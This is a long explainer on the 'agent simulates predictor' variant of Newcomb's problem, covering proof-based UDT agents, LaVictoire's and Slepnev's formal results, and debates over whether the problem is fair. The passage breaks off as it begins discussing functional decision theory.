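LaVictoire estimated that the length of the PA proof would grow in proportion to the number of steps in the run. A reader pointed out that this is too low if we count symbols, the measure that determines how long it takes to find or check a proof. The obvious proof lists the contents of the program's memory after every step. After t steps the memory may hold about t symbols, so the proof for a run of T steps can require about T²/2 symbols, or 500 billion for a million steps. The reader was also unsure whether PA could prove each step from the last in a fixed number of lines, but expected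 the total to grow no faster than some power of T. The lemma still holds, because the predictor has no limit on proof length and the argument in ZFC doesn't require writing the proof out.

ZFC's own proof must be short, however, or the agent will not find it. The agent's running time is enormous, since 50 different symbols and an N of only 1,000 already give about 10^1,699 strings to check. But ZFC can prove in general that a search through all proofs up to a given length ends, and this result then applies to the agent's particular N. Writing N down takes about log N digits, so the proof needs a fixed number of symbols plus a number that grows like log N. For large N, this total is much less than N.

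### The proof that the agent takes one box

With the lemma in place, the success case takes six steps. Like LaVictoire, we assume from outside that ZFC is consistent.

1. ZFC proves that the agent returns 1 or 2, because the search is finite and the last line of the program covers the case where it finds nothing. The lemma therefore applies, and ZFC proves that A() = 1 exactly when PA proves "A() = 1".
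2. ZFC reasons about one-boxing. If A() = 1, then PA proves it. PA does not also prove "A() = 2", because that would be false and PA is sound. So the predictor finds the proof of one-boxing and fills the box. ZFC thus proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000".
3. ZFC reasons about two-boxing in the same way. If A() = 2, then PA proves that and does not prove "A() = 1", so the box is empty. ZFC thus proves "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". For a large enough N, this proof and the one in step 2 are both shorter than N symbols.
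4. In its first pass, the agent looks for a proof that some action implies $1,001,000. Suppose it found one and took the action. ZFC could then verify the agent's run, prove that it took that action, and conclude that U() = 1,001,000. But steps 2 and 3 show that ZFC also proves that U() is either 1,000,000 or 1,000. ZFC would be inconsistent, so the first pass finds nothing.
5. In its second pass, the agent looks for a proof that some action implies $1,000,000. It finds the proof from step 2 and returns 1. Checking two-boxing first would make no difference. If ZFC had a proof that two-boxing implies $1,000,000, the agent would take both boxes, and ZFC would prove that U() is both 1,000,000 and 1,000.
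6. The agent's run is finite and ends in 1, so PA proves "A() = 1". The predictor eventually finds the proof and returns 1. The opaque box contains the million, and the agent takes it.

The steps are listed in logical rather than chronological order. In the story, the predictor fills the box first, after searching proofs in PA until it finds one that describes the agent's entire run. The predictor has in effect simulated the agent, but the agent has not simulated the predictor and could not do so within its limit.

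### Knowing the conditional without knowing the prediction

Before it chooses, the agent has proved what the predictor will do if it one-boxes. It has not proved what the predictor will do.

| Statement | Does ZFC prove it within the agent's limit? |
|---|---|
| If A() = 1, then Ω() = 1 | Yes |
| If A() = 2, then Ω() = 2 | Yes |
| Ω() = 1 | No, although a much longer proof exists |
| Ω() = 2 | No, and it is false |

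If ZFC is consistent, the agent cannot find a proof of the prediction, unless that proof is so close to N symbols long that a few more lines would not fit within N.

Suppose ZFC had a shorter proof that Ω() = 1. The code of U() pays $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when Ω() = 1, so a few more lines would prove "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,001,000". The agent would find this in its first pass and take both boxes. PA would then prove "A() = 2", and the predictor would return 2. Since ZFC can verify all of this, it would prove both Ω() = 1 and Ω() = 2, a contradiction.

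If there were a short proof that Ω() = 2, it would also lead to a contradiction, though by a less natural route. ZFC would prove from the lemma that A() is not 1. It would then prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,001,000", because a false premise implies anything. The agent would find this spurious proof in its first pass and take one box. PA would prove that it had done so, and the predictor would return 1 rather than 2.

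So a short proof of either prediction would make the agent falsify that prediction, as the contrarian does. But the proof-based agent remains predictable because it acts before it could find any proof of the prediction. The predictor can then correctly predict that the agent will one-box.

The six steps above are a short proof that the agent takes one box, but the agent cannot repeat them because step 4 assumes that ZFC is consistent. We can assume this from outside, while the agent reasons in ZFC and cannot prove it. If the agent could repeat the steps, it would prove that A() = 1, then that the box is full, and would take both boxes. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post gives the same explanation for the ordinary problem. The agent can find the honest proof for each action, but it cannot conclude that there are no other proofs for it to find. It could settle this by tracing its own run, but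 that proof is much longer than N.

The agent also needs its stronger axioms. PA can prove in general that if the agent returns 1, then PA proves that it does. But the predictor acts on the first proof it finds. If PA were unsound, it might also prove "A() = 2" about an agent that takes one box, and the predictor might find that proof first and leave the box empty. ZFC rules this out by proving that PA is sound. An agent that reasoned only in PA could not use the same short argument, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. If the agent and the predictor swap both axioms and search limits, the same decision procedure makes the agent take both boxes.

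Soares and Fallenstein point out that proof-based UDT can find the best option only if a proof of its payoff exists. There may be no such proof in a world with random events, where an action does not determine the payoff. PA may also be too weak to prove the payoff when other agents are searching for proofs about what the agent will do. In LaVictoire's case the predictor is such an agent, and ZFC is strong enough for the proof. Nobody could run the search in practice, but Soares and Fallenstein intend proof-based UDT as a definition of the best choice, not a practical program.

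## When does the same kind of agent take both boxes and get a thousand?

Suppose the agent and the predictor swap both their axioms and their search limits. The predictor now reasons in ZFC but looks only at proofs of at most N symbols, while the agent reasons in PA with no limit. The agent uses the same method as before, but LaVictoire showed that it now takes both boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

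```
Ω():
    for each proof in ZFC of at most N symbols:
        if the proof establishes "A() = 1" then return 1
        if the proof establishes "A() = 2" then return 2
    return 2

A():
    for payoff u = 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0:
        for action a = 1, then 2:
            if PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u" then return a
    return 2
```

Assume for the moment that the agent can always tell whether PA proves a statement.

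### The proof that the agent takes both boxes

The predictor's search is finite, so Ω() returns 1 or 2, and PA can prove which, because a proof can include every step of the run. By the lemma from the success case, applied to the predictor instead of the agent, ZFC proves that Ω() = 1 if and only if PA proves "Ω() = 1", and the same holds for Ω() = 2.

Suppose the predictor returns 1. PA proves this, and a few more lines about the code of U() give a proof of "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,001,000". The agent looks for this payoff in its first pass. It checks one-boxing before two-boxing, so we have to rule out a proof of "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,001,000". If PA had such a proof, the agent would take one box and get $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so there is no such proof, and the agent finds the one for two-boxing and takes both boxes.

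Now suppose that the predictor returns 2. The box is empty, so U() can return only 0 or 1,000, and PA proves "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". The agent finds this proof in its third pass unless it has already acted on another one. If PA proved that some action implied $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, the agent would take that action and get less, so PA would again have proved a falsehood. The agent can't act on a proof that one-boxing implies $1,000 either, because it would get nothing and the proof would be false. It therefore takes both boxes in this case too.

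This whole argument can be carried out in ZFC. As in the success case, the proof needs only general facts about PA and finite searches, so its length grows like log N and, for large N, fits within the predictor's limit. The predictor finds this proof, or another with the same conclusion, and returns 2. Assuming, from outside ZFC, that ZFC is consistent, the predictor does not find a proof of "A() = 1" first. The box stays empty and the agent gets $1,000.

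The predictor reaches this result without knowing what it will predict, because it proves that the agent would take both boxes whether the prediction is 1 or 2.

The agent knows the prediction, and from it PA derives "A() = 1 implies U() = 0". This proof is spurious, since the predictor returned 2 only because the agent takes both boxes. Starting the search with the highest payoff doesn't protect the agent here, because the proof only requires showing what the predictor did. The bottom-up agent went wrong because of a proof that required showing it would not one-box. One reader of LaVictoire's proof accepted that two-boxing might be right in this case, but still worried that PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing without also proving that it pays a million.

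### Getting the agent to finish its search

As written, the agent never chooses. The box is empty, so PA has no proof that any action implies $1,001,000. The agent's first pass checks PA's proofs one by one for such a proof, and it never ends because there are infinitely many proofs to check. The predictor's unlimited search in the success case does end, because it makes a single pass looking for either of two statements, and PA proves one of them.

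The agent could run its four passes side by side and act on whichever proof it found first. This search would end, but the agent might make the wrong choice. Once a proof in PA includes a record of the predictor's run, it takes only a few more lines to prove either that one-boxing pays 0 or that two-boxing pays 1,000. If the agent found the proof about one-boxing first, it would take one box and get nothing.

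One repair is to give the agent a finite limit M far larger than N. M must be large enough for a proof in PA to write out any possible run of the predictor's program. Even for an N of 1,000, the predictor may have about 10^1,699 strings to check, and a record of the full search needs at least one symbol for each. The predictor's actual run is much shorter, since it stops when it finds its proof. But the short argument in ZFC doesn't establish when the predictor stops, so the argument has to cover a search that checks every string.

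M is part of the agent's program, and any proof about the agent has to quote that program. The number of strings of N symbols has about 1.7N digits, so if M were written out in full, a predictor limited to N symbols could not even state that the agent takes both boxes. The agent's program must instead define M by a formula such as 10^(10N), which takes only a few more symbols to write than N does. The proof above then works for large N.

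The other repair is a halting oracle, like the one Benson-Tilsen's agents consult. The oracle determines whether any given program halts, so to find out whether PA proves a statement, the agent asks about a program that searches PA's proofs and halts if it finds a proof of that statement. If no proof exists, the agent learns this and goes on to the next payoff. There are four payoffs and two actions, so it asks at most eight questions. In the failure case, the first five answers are "no" and the sixth is "yes", because PA proves that two-boxing implies $1,000.

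Soares and Fallenstein also assume a halting oracle when they state proof-based UDT. The predictor can still reason about an agent with an oracle, even though the agent isn't an ordinary program, because what it returns depends only on which statements PA proves. "A() = 2" is therefore still a statement of arithmetic that ZFC can prove.

### The version with two levels of oracle

LaVictoire also presented a version, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, in which neither side has a limit on proof length. Both have oracles, but one is more powerful than the other.

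This version uses Π1 statements. A Π1 statement claims that every whole number has a certain property, which a program can check for any given number in finite time. Examples are "this program never stops" and "PA is consistent", which claims that no number encodes a proof in PA of a contradiction. If a Π1 statement is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can verify it. If the statement is true, PA may be unable to prove it, as with PA's own consistency.

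The system PA+Π1 is PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. For any program, it proves either that the program stops or that it never does, so it is like PA with a halting oracle built in. Determining everything that PA+Π1 proves requires a second-level oracle, which determines whether a program stops even when that program uses an ordinary halting oracle.

In the failure case, the agent reasons in PA+Π1 and has the second-level oracle. The predictor reasons in ZFC and has an ordinary halting oracle, which it uses to check whether ZFC proves "A() = 1" or "A() = 2". LaVictoire's lemma for this setting covers any statement built from Π1 statements with "and", "or" and "not". For each such statement, ZFC proves that the statement's truth is equivalent to its provability in PA+Π1.

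If PA+Π1 proves the statement, it is true, because ZFC can prove that PA+Π1 is sound. For the converse, the statement can be written as alternatives joined by "or", each made of Π1 statements and denials of Π1 statements joined by "and". If the statement is true, at least one alternative is true. Every Π1 statement in that alternative is an axiom of PA+Π1, and each denied Π1 statement has a counterexample that PA can check. So PA+Π1 proves the alternative, and therefore the whole statement.

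"ZFC does not prove A() = 1" is a Π1 statement, since it means that no number encodes such a proof. The predictor's output depends only on statements of this kind, so PA+Π1 proves the prediction, whichever it is. As before, ZFC then proves that the agent takes both boxes after either prediction, the predictor's oracle reports that ZFC proves "A() = 2", and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent and the predictor exchange their systems and oracles, the agent takes one box and gets $1 million.

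The losing agent's axioms, PA+Π1, are in one respect stronger than the predictor's, ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, "ZFC is consistent" is a true Π1 statement, so it is an axiom of PA+Π1, although ZFC cannot prove it. This doesn't help the agent, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. The agent could rely on the predictor only if PA+Π1 proved that whatever ZFC proves about A() is true, and it doesn't.

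### Slepnev's model and the extra axiom

Slepnev's original formal version of ASP gives the predictor a smaller advantage than ZFC has over PA. The agent uses a formal system S, and the predictor can use S plus the axiom that S is consistent. The agent examines all proofs in S of up to M symbols and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor examines proofs of up to N symbols. M is so much larger than N that the agent can write out the predictor's entire run.

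Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor doesn't yet know X, but it can reason as follows:

1. The agent will write out the predictor's run and learn X. It will therefore prove that one-boxing implies a payoff of X and that two-boxing implies X + 1,000.
2. Suppose the agent takes one box anyway. It must also have proved that one-boxing implies some payoff at least as high as X + 1,000.
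3. S has then proved two different payoffs for one-boxing. Both can be right only if the agent does not one-box, so S proves that A() is not 1.
4. The agent did take one box, however, so S also proves that A() = 1, by writing out the agent's run. This makes S inconsistent.
5. The extra axiom says that S is consistent. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

The predictor needs the axiom only to rule out an agent that one-boxes because its own proofs contradict each other. In a comment on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev described the consistency of the agent's system as an extreme example of something that is easy for the predictor to prove and impossible for the agent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the agent's system cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent (*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*).

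Without the extra axiom, if S is consistent, the predictor could find no proof of what the agent does. If S had a proof of at most N symbols that the agent two-boxes, the agent would find it too. It would derive from "A() is not 1" that one-boxing implies $1,001,000, and take one box. A short proof that the agent one-boxes would likewise lead it to take both.

In that case the problem has to specify a default, and Slepnev thought the opaque box should stay empty. The agent then learns from the predictor's run that the box is empty, takes both, and gets $1,000. The payoff is the same with or without the axiom, but the predictor leaves the box empty with the axiom because it has proved that the agent will take both, and without it because it has proved nothing.

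One reader thought the predictor's advantage might be unfair, but noted that giving the agent a matching axiom, that the predictor's system is consistent, would make both systems inconsistent. If the agent's system were inconsistent, the predictor's system could prove this, which would contradict its axiom that the agent's system is consistent. The agent could therefore use its new axiom to prove its own system consistent, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency.

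Better protection against spurious proofs does not stop the agent from taking both boxes either. *A model of UDT without proof limits* describes an agent that first finds a proof of some payoff for each action, the longest of which has length L. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. Otherwise it takes the action with the best payoff. This check is meant to exclude spurious proofs, because a spurious proof and an honest proof about the same action would together show that the agent does not take it. The agent would then take it, so a sound system cannot contain both proofs within the range of the check.

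In ASP this check prevents the predictor from finding the proof it needs. Suppose a predictor using the same system as the agent proved "A() = 1" in at most N symbols. The code of U() contains N, so if N is written out in digits, L is at least the number of digits in N, and so 10^L is greater than N. Unless the proof is right at the limit, the agent would find it during its check, derive that it does not two-box, and so take both boxes. A reader made essentially this point in the comments and concluded that the agent could not get the million.

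Slepnev answered that the predictor in his model has a stronger system, so a proof that is long in the agent's system might be short in the predictor's. The reader replied that the agent would still have to prove that the predictor is always right, and that this probably depends on the consistency of the agent's own system. The discussion ended with the observation that this agent provably fails in ASP, though an agent that looks for proofs of a different form might succeed.

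### A predictor that looks only for proofs of one-boxing

Another reader thought ASP was underspecified because it did not say what happens when the predictor finds no proof. He suggested a simpler predictor, which looks for a proof of "A() = 1" of length up to N, fills the box if it finds one, and otherwise leaves it empty. He compared it to FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against other programs whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. One can prove with Löb's theorem that two FairBots cooperate with each other.

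Slepnev thought that a UDT agent would still take both boxes, because it can still write out the predictor's run. If the predictor had found a proof of "A() = 1", the agent would know that the box was full and would take both boxes for $1,001,000, which would make the proved statement false. A predictor with a sound proof system therefore finds no such proof and leaves the box empty. The agent learns this and takes both boxes for $1,000.

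This predictor doesn't need stronger axioms than the agent, because it never has to prove that the agent takes both boxes. It can use PA, or even a weaker system, with any N small enough for the agent to write out the predictor's run.

The reader pointed out that the predictor might not need a direct proof of one-boxing, because a short proof that the agent one-boxes whenever the box is full might be enough. Ignoring proof lengths, if the predictor's system S proves "Ω() = 1 implies A() = 1", the argument goes through as follows. From the predictor's code, S also proves that if S proves "A() = 1", then Ω() = 1. S therefore proves "if S proves A() = 1, then A() = 1", and by Löb's theorem it proves "A() = 1". The predictor finds the proof and fills the box. When proof length is limited, N must be large enough to fit this argument.

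An agent modelled on FairBot meets this condition. It looks for a proof that the box is full, takes one box if it finds one, and otherwise takes both. Proof-based UDT takes both boxes when the box is full, because it also works out what two-boxing would pay. Slepnev commented that, to cooperate as FairBot does, an agent must look only for one-sided proofs. FairBot never checks whether it would gain by defecting against an opponent it has proved will cooperate.

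### What separates the two cases

The table compares LaVictoire's two cases, using a finite limit or an oracle so that the agent's search ends in the failure case.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whose axioms are stronger | The agent's (ZFC) | The predictor's (ZFC) |
| Whose search is longer | The predictor's | The agent's |
| What the agent can prove about the predictor | That it predicts correctly, but not what it predicts | What it predicts, but not that it predicts correctly |
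| What the predictor can prove about the agent | That it one-boxes, by writing out its run | That it two-boxes, by a short argument covering both predictions |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A proof-based agent with a sound system cannot prove, comfortably within its limit, both what the prediction is and that the prediction is correct. If it could, it would derive, as in the success case, that the action it was not predicted to take implies $1,001,000. It would then take that action and make the prediction wrong.

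The agent gets the million if it can prove that the predictor will be right about it but cannot find a proof of what the prediction is. If it can find that proof, it gets $1,000. A longer search can find the proof, which is why more computing power can hurt. But LaVictoire's swap changes both the axioms and the search limits, so we need to change them separately to see what each contributes.

Suppose the agent has both advantages, so that it reasons in ZFC and can write out the run of a predictor that reasons in PA and searches only up to N symbols. If the predictor found a proof that the agent one-boxes, the agent would know that the box was full and take both boxes. PA would then have proved something false, which is impossible because PA is sound. The predictor therefore finds no proof and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent's stronger axioms don't help because it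 has already worked out the prediction.

The agent can still get only $1,000 when the predictor has both advantages, meaning that the agent reasons in PA and its search is too short to reach the prediction. PA cannot rule out that ZFC falsely proves the agent two-boxes, so the agent has no reason to trust the prediction and can't use LaVictoire's argument to show that one-boxing implies $1,000,000. If it finds no other proof, it reaches the last line of its program and takes both boxes.

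How much the agent has to prove depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor looks only for proofs of one-boxing, a false proof of two-boxing doesn't affect its prediction. PA can prove that if the agent one-boxes, a predictor with enough room will find a proof of this in the record of the agent's run and fill the box. An agent with weaker axioms and a short search can then win the million if ZFC is consistent.

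The effect of computing power also depends on what the agent does with the prediction. Like the losing agent, the agent modelled on FairBot can write out the predictor's whole run. It finds that the box is full, takes only that box, and gets $1,000,000 if the predictor looks only for proofs of one-boxing and can search proofs long enough to include the argument from Löb's theorem.

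## Is the loss the agent's fault, or is the problem unfair?

Proof-based UDT works out the prediction, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, although the agent modelled on FairBot can use the same knowledge to win the million. Some people think the proof-based agent makes a mistake, while others defend its choice or call the problem unfair.

### Another program would have earned more

The simplest case against the agent is that the one-line program "return 1" earns a thousand times as much. If the aim is money, a method that does so much worse than a trivial program looks bad. Supporters of functional decision theory accept this kind of argument. Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they measure how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent.

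*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) gives the classic reply that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich but still be irrational. Lewis preferred to call these people "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before they choose and their choice does not cause it to be there.

It is easy to invent cases where irrationality is beneficial. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Richard Chappell imagines a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimal level. People would be better off below that level, but this doesn't make poor reasoning rational.

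A two-boxer can envy one-boxers and still think taking both boxes is right. Yudkowsky quotes a dialogue from James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, in which Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene, who refused it, is rich. Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse, because the predictor would then have given her the million. But she is wishing for Irene's options, and still thinks anyone with either set of options should take the $1,000. A two-boxer can defend the agent in ASP in the same way, because its opaque box is already empty and taking only that box would get it nothing.

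Gibbard and Harper also described a version in which people open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Out of a million subjects, 10,000 find $1 million, and only 100 of those take the extra $1,000. The other 9,900 leave it, and say that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of person who took it. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking it. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave it, and concluded that the argument from one-boxers' wealth must be flawed.

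The agent in ASP is in much the same position, except that it learns what is in the box by calculation. Evidential decision theorists therefore can't use the argument from wealth against it, since an agent following their theory would also take both boxes. Only someone who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they know the other box is full can use that argument.

Yudkowsky accepts that consequence. He points out that leaving the money looks absurd only by the standards of the theories in dispute. If a new theory had to agree with the old one about every decision, nobody could have a reason to switch. He prefers to compare theories by what their users end up with. But Chappell's demon also makes some people better off than others, so Yudkowsky needs a way to distinguish the predictor from the demon.

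### Paying for a choice and paying for a method

Yudkowsky argues that the predictor responds only to what an agent chooses, not to how it reached the choice. He calls a problem decision-determined if the steps that produce the payoff depend on nothing about the agent except what it chooses, or would choose, in decisions it actually faces. In Newcomb's problem, those steps depend on the agent's choice twice, once when the predictor decides whether to fill the box and again when the agent picks.

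The steps may involve chance, so a predictor that fills the box for one-boxers with a probability of 90% still meets the definition. Nozick's predictor doesn't meet it, because it leaves the box empty for anyone who decides at random, and so someone who takes one box because of a coin toss gets less than someone who takes one box after thinking.

A record of past results cannot show that a problem is decision-determined. In Yudkowsky's example, vaccine B makes people with a particular gene ill for a month and people without it ill for only a day. Everyone who has chosen B so far happened to carry the gene. The record therefore shows a month of illness for everyone who chose B and a week for everyone who chose vaccine A, as if only the choice mattered. To classify a problem, we have to ask what would happen to every possible agent, including those that have never faced it.

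Causal decision theorists can define fairness differently, counting as fair only what Yudkowsky calls action-determined problems, where the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. They do as well as anyone could on these problems. Newcomb's problem is not one of them, because the predictor responds to an act the agent has yet to perform. A commenter on the post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly calls Newcomb's problem unfair because the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option, and usefulness is a causal notion.

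Yudkowsky replies with a case from Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and rescuing him would cost the only driver nearby $20. He promises her $100 when they reach town, but she can tell whether he will really pay. If she is selfish, she will leave him there unless she expects the money. Her decision depends on what he will later choose, even though she doesn't care whether he is rational. So predicted choices can affect how people treat each other without anyone setting out to reward irrationality.

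### Is ASP like paying people to choose alphabetically?

A problem would clearly be unfair if a predictor read each agent's program and paid $1,000,000 only to those that always pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent that maximizes expected utility would get nothing whichever option it picked, even if it picked the same one as the alphabetical agent. Without the predictor, if the alphabetically first option also paid the most, both agents would pick it and get the same amount.

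Chris Leong's *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* asks whether ASP is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on the agent's decision. Leong was inclined to agree, but he noted that the predictor in ASP is reliable only for agents below a certain complexity, so how the agent computes its choice seems to matter.

A small example supports him. In one version of ASP, the predictor searches for a proof of "A() = 1" of up to N symbols and leaves the box empty if it finds none. The program "return 1" gets the million. Another program does a calculation far too long for the predictor to follow, then takes one box if the result is even and both if it is odd. If the result is even, this program also takes one box, but the predictor finds no proof that it will, so the box is empty and the program gets nothing. The two programs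 make the same choice but receive different amounts, so this version of ASP is not decision-determined.

But this unfairness affects only one-boxers. If the predictor's system is sound, it never proves that a two-boxer takes one box, so every two-boxer, including the losing agent, gets $1,000, however it computes. The predictor does not penalize computing power. A program that ran the whole prediction, ignored the result and returned 1 would get the million, because there is a short proof that it returns 1. In the alphabetical problem, by contrast, a maximizer cannot get the money whatever it chooses.

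The agent still has some grounds for complaint. To get the million, it would have to take one box in a way the predictor can foresee, and its method of choosing doesn't allow that. One participant in the LessWrong discussions placed ASP between the two cases. The payoff depends on how the agent computes, but the problem seemed more reasonable to the participant than one that rewards choosing alphabetically, which a maximizer could win only by ceasing to maximize.

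### What may a predictor look at?

One reader of Slepnev's post thought ASP was ill-posed because it let the predictor examine the agent's decision theory and not just its strategy. In this reader's scheme, a decision theory takes a description of the world and the agent's preferences and produces a strategy, which is a function from observations to decisions. The world then takes the strategy and produces an outcome. The predictor is part of the world, so it may examine only the strategy.

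Under this rule, ASP becomes easy. The agent makes no observations, so its strategy is to take either one box or two, and a predictor that can see the strategy has nothing to work out. If we instead counted the calculated prediction as an observation, there would be four strategies, the ones in the earlier table of responses to the prediction, and taking one box whatever the prediction would guarantee the million.

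But the rule works by giving the predictor what it is supposed to infer from the agent's code. Chappell's demon also examines people's reasoning, but it punishes them for the reasoning itself, whereas the predictor uses the agent's reasoning only as evidence of what the agent will choose.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also forbids predictors from using information about an agent's decision theory. Its reason is that every problem that pays $1,000,000 only to users of causal decision theory has a mirror image that pays only users of functional decision theory. If we give both the same weight, they cancel out and don't help us decide which theory is better.

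This is a good reason to ignore demons, but a weaker one for ignoring ASP. The mirror image of ASP would need a predictor that rewards agents for working out its prediction and then taking both boxes, and we have no particular reason to expect one. ASP's own predictor is more plausible, because a weak player would understandably expect a strong one to exploit whatever it can calculate.

Wei Dai replied to Leong that he considers a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He believes Drescher distilled ASP from a bargaining problem, the game of writing down integers. (Soares and Fallenstein credit that game to Slepnev, but Dai could not find it in the work they cite and believes he was the first to propose it as a difficulty for UDT.) Leong answered that real problems can be unfair too, and that being too good at reasoning can even give other agents a reason to get rid of you.

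Leong also suspected that an agent could not do better in ASP without doing worse elsewhere. Dai disagreed, arguing that if one theory does well on problems like ASP and another does well on the rest, an agent could identify its problem and then use the appropriate theory. This combined procedure would itself be a decision theory that does well on both. But the predictor examines the agent's whole program, including the part that selects a theory. The agent would get the million only if the predictor could foresee that the agent would select the one-boxing theory and keep to it.

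Slepnev could not find a definition of fairness that settled the matter. He had defined three classes of fair problem for UDT: one-player games written as trees of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. The three turned out to be basically equivalent, and none covers ordinary programs without oracles. ASP fit none of them, and he agreed that it did not seem fair in spirit. Jessica Taylor replied that some formal definitions do include ASP. If the agent plays many rounds against a predictor that learns from earlier ones, the prediction comes to depend only on the agent's policy, although an agent that cares little about later rounds may still take both boxes.

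### What the agent cannot prove

A comment on LaVictoire's post suggests that the agent may be right to take both boxes. In both LaVictoire's failure case and Slepnev's model, the agent's formal system does not prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so as far as the agent can prove, the predictor might have left the box empty because of a false proof.

Ordinary one-boxers give up the $1,000 only because they trust the predictor. They would also take both boxes if the predictor were a stranger with no record, because they would have no reason to trust it. We trust ZFC and can see that the prediction is correct, but the agent can use only what it can prove.

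The same comment nevertheless raised the concern that PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing without also proving that it pays a million. Both conditionals are vacuously true, since the agent takes both boxes. If the agent could prove both, neither would seem a guide to the value of one-boxing, and if it could prove neither, it would have no verdict on one-boxing. Because it can prove only the unfavourable one, its ignorance about the predictor leads to a definite verdict against one-boxing.

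Whether the loss is the agent's fault depends on whether we hold the prediction fixed when we compare its choices. A causal decision theorist would hold it fixed and say that the agent has proved the right conditional, because the box is in fact empty and taking it alone would get nothing. The agent's reasoning is at fault only if we think the prediction should vary with the choice.

Ignorance can't fully explain the loss. The agent that reasons in PA+Π1 has the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, and an agent that reasons in ZFC can prove that a predictor limited to PA is sound. Both still get $1,000 if they can work out the prediction. A person might have watched the predictor succeed a thousand times, as in Yudkowsky's version of the ordinary problem. That record is good evidence of whether the box is full, but only until she works out the answer herself.

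An agent that was certain of both the prediction and its accuracy would also be certain of what it was going to do. Lewis considered someone this sure of their own choice when answering an objection to his argument about wealth. He held that such a person is no longer deliberating, and that evidential decision theory then does not distinguish the rational act from the irrational one. So evidential decision theory would not recommend that this agent take one box, because it would no longer rank the two acts.

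### The predictor as a rock

The participant who compared the predictor to a rock defended the agent without appealing to its ignorance. They argued that if someone finds an empty box and a rock with "two-boxing" painted on it, taking both boxes is obviously right. In ASP, Drescher's argument about what the agent will do explains only why the problem includes a rock with that label.

The comparison with the one-line program then proves nothing, because that program faces a different problem, with a rock labelled "one-boxing" beside a full box. We could assign good and bad problems to any agents we liked, and their payoffs would not show which agent chose well. The participant called the contrary assumption "explicit dependence bias". Likewise, the human in the number game is in effect a rock with a 9 on it, so the agent's best reply is to write 1.

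This view does not require two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because the agent there can prove that the prediction matches its choice, which makes the dependence part of the problem it faces. The stronger agent in ASP has no such proof to act on.

Another participant agreed that the prediction does not depend on the agent's choice in UDT's sense, but questioned whether an agent should use that sense when deciding. Appealing to UDT can't settle this, because UDT is the theory under examination. The first participant replied that the arguments for UDT's notion of dependence might still turn out to be good enough. Dai returned to the discussion 13 years later and rejected the comparison with a rock, arguing that the predictor reasons about the agent.

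The comparison to a rock has another problem. In LaVictoire's success case, the predictor is also a fixed program with only one possible output, but the agent can treat that output as depending on its choice because it can't calculate it. So whether a predictor counts as a rock depends partly on which agent faces it. The comparison may excuse the agent's choice once it has calculated the prediction, but it doesn't show that acting on the calculation was a good method.

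### Facts about the set-up and the meaning of "rational"

Some of these disagreements arise because people are picturing different versions of the problem. How far the predictor can search, and what it does when it finds no proof, determine whether it treats all one-boxers alike. The agent's axioms determine whether it has reason to trust the prediction. Both questions have definite answers once the two programs are written out. Dai and Leong's dispute is also factual once they agree which problems count, because either some procedure does well in ASP without doing worse on the other problems or no procedure does.

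People can agree on how both programs work, that the agent would get nothing by taking only the empty box, and that a different program would have found the box full, yet still disagree about whether the agent is rational. One comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* attributes this disagreement to two meanings of "rational". Causal decision theory applies the word to an act in a given situation, while UDT and FDT apply it to a procedure across all situations. A rational procedure can therefore produce an irrational act without contradiction. Rachel's defence relies on the first meaning, and the comparison with the one-line program relies on the second.

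Another commenter suggested dropping the word, since everyone agrees that more money is better and that dying in the desert is worse. Someone replied that we would still have to say whether we meant the outcome of one decision or the outcome of having a certain procedure. Yudkowsky claims to have shown only that users of causal decision theory, facing a decision-determined problem such as Newcomb's, will wish they had a different way of deciding. He doesn't claim to have shown that the theory is irrational.

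The programs also don't determine what the losing agent would have got by taking one box. It would have got nothing if we hold the prediction fixed, and $1,000,000 if we let the prediction change with the choice.

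## What does functional decision theory say when the prediction can be worked out?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent comparing its options should vary everything that depends on the output of its decision function and hold the rest fixed. So the prediction should change with the choice exactly when it depends on that output. But FDT doesn't specify how to tell what depends on the output, and the agent's choice in ASP depends on how this is settled.

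### The formula and the ordinary problem

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by a formula that takes three inputs and returns an action:

```
FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E( V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) )
```

P is a probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs, both about ordinary facts, such as whether the box is full, and about the outputs of mathematical functions. For example, P has a variable for 6,288 + 1,048 and should assign most of the probability to 7,336. G is a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. x is what the agent has observed. V is the value of the outcome, here in dollars, and E is its expected value.

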